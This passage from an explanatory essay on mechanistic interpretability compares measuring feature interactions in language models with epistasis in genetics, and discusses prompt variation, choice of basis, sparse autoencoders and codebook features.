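Using attention heads as features avoids needing a dictionary, but a head may do different things in different prompts. Suppose a head raises a logit by 1 in half the prompts and lowers it by 1 in the others. Its average effect is zero, although it changes the logit in every prompt. Erramilli warns that averaging over varied prompts can blend several mechanisms into a result that accurately describes none of them.

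Geneticists have a similar problem when a mutation helps in one environment and harms in another. They treat the environment as another variable and measure its interaction with the gene. Someone studying a network could do the same with the type of prompt if the relevant types are known, but the differences between types can be subtle. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), the word "entertainment" activates one internal code in a negative film review and a different one in a positive review.

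Prompts also vary in length. A twelve-word prompt has four times as many masks as a ten-word one, so the two don't share a space of combinations.

The same problem arises in proteins when mutations insert or delete amino acids. Inserting one amino acid after position 20 moves the old position 21 to 22 and shifts every later position by one. Biologists therefore align related sequences and mark missing amino acids as gaps, which can serve as a twenty-first state alongside the 20 amino acids. This works well for close relatives, but distant ones may have several equally plausible alignments, and the measured effect of a site then depends on which alignment the biologist chooses. The receptor and GB1 libraries avoid this problem because they contain only substitutions.

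Two unrelated prompts have no common ancestor that would justify aligning them. Experimenters can write prompts from a template, as in the name task in GPT-2 small, so that each word has a fixed role, but the results then apply to that template. The number of heads and layers doesn't depend on the prompt's length, but anyone studying activations at a particular position still has to specify which positions correspond across prompts.

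### Declaring a basis and comparing several

The simplest remedy is to state the basis and report interactions relative to it. Erramilli recommends choosing the basis, the size of the intervention, the prompts and the intended use before measuring anything. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, similarly writes each result as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. An experiment that swaps each internal variable with 10% probability supports a different claim from one that swaps each with 50% probability.

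Researchers who use an SAE need to publish the trained dictionary itself, because repeating the training method would produce different features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting how stable the features are across training runs as well as how well they reconstruct the activations. Stating the basis lets others check a result, but the result may not hold in another basis.

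Comparing bases gives more information. In the compiled program, the output was interactive before the detector existed and additive afterward, which showed where the conjunction had already been computed. In the SAE experiment, the comparison showed that the low interaction share depended partly on the directions, not only on the region of activation space.

An analyst could go further and search for the simplest basis. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) looks for directions that leave few connections between features in neighbouring layers. Its companion paper, *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), proves that the method removes all unnecessary connections if each layer is a linear function of the one before. These connections differ from epistasis, which a linear network does not have. An analyst who searched for the basis with the least epistasis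 would need to test it on new prompts, because rotations have enough free parameters to fit chance patterns in a small sample.

### Networks with discrete codes

A more drastic remedy is to restrict the network to a finite list of internal states. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) add a *codebook*, a list of learned vectors called codes, to parts of a trained transformer. At each step, the network replaces its activations with the sum of the k closest codes, so each code is either on or off. Further training lets the network adapt to this restriction.

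When k is 1, a codebook closely resembles a genetic site because only one code is present at a time. Tamkin and colleagues tested this case on sequences generated by a simple machine with 100 states. The network had only 128 neurons in each feed-forward layer, but it learned separate codes for the machine's states and for 686 combinations of a state and a digit. The state codes identified states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. Replacing one state's codes with another's in the feed-forward layers shifted the predictions almost entirely to the new state. Changing a single layer had much less effect, which suggests that the other layers can compensate.

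This discreteness reduced performance. The original network produced valid transitions 97% of the time, compared with 64% for the version with one code at a time in both its attention and feed-forward layers. Allowing 128 codes at a time raised this to 96%, but one code could then displace another from the 128 places, so an experimenter could no longer treat them as independent features. In a language model with 410 million parameters, adding a codebook with eight active codes to each attention head lowered next-word accuracy from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the accuracy of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters.

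Even with k = 1, two codebooks with 10,000 codes each have 100 million possible pairs, compared with 400 for two protein sites, so an experimenter would have to study a small selection of codes. The codes are also learned, so another training run might produce different ones.

The largest limitation is that further training creates a new network. Its interactions may differ from those of the original, which is usually the network researchers want to understand. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) instead fits a codebook to the activations of a frozen model. But the model still computes with its continuous activations, so the codes only approximate them. When Tamkin and colleagues ran a network on codes without retraining it, it performed much worse.
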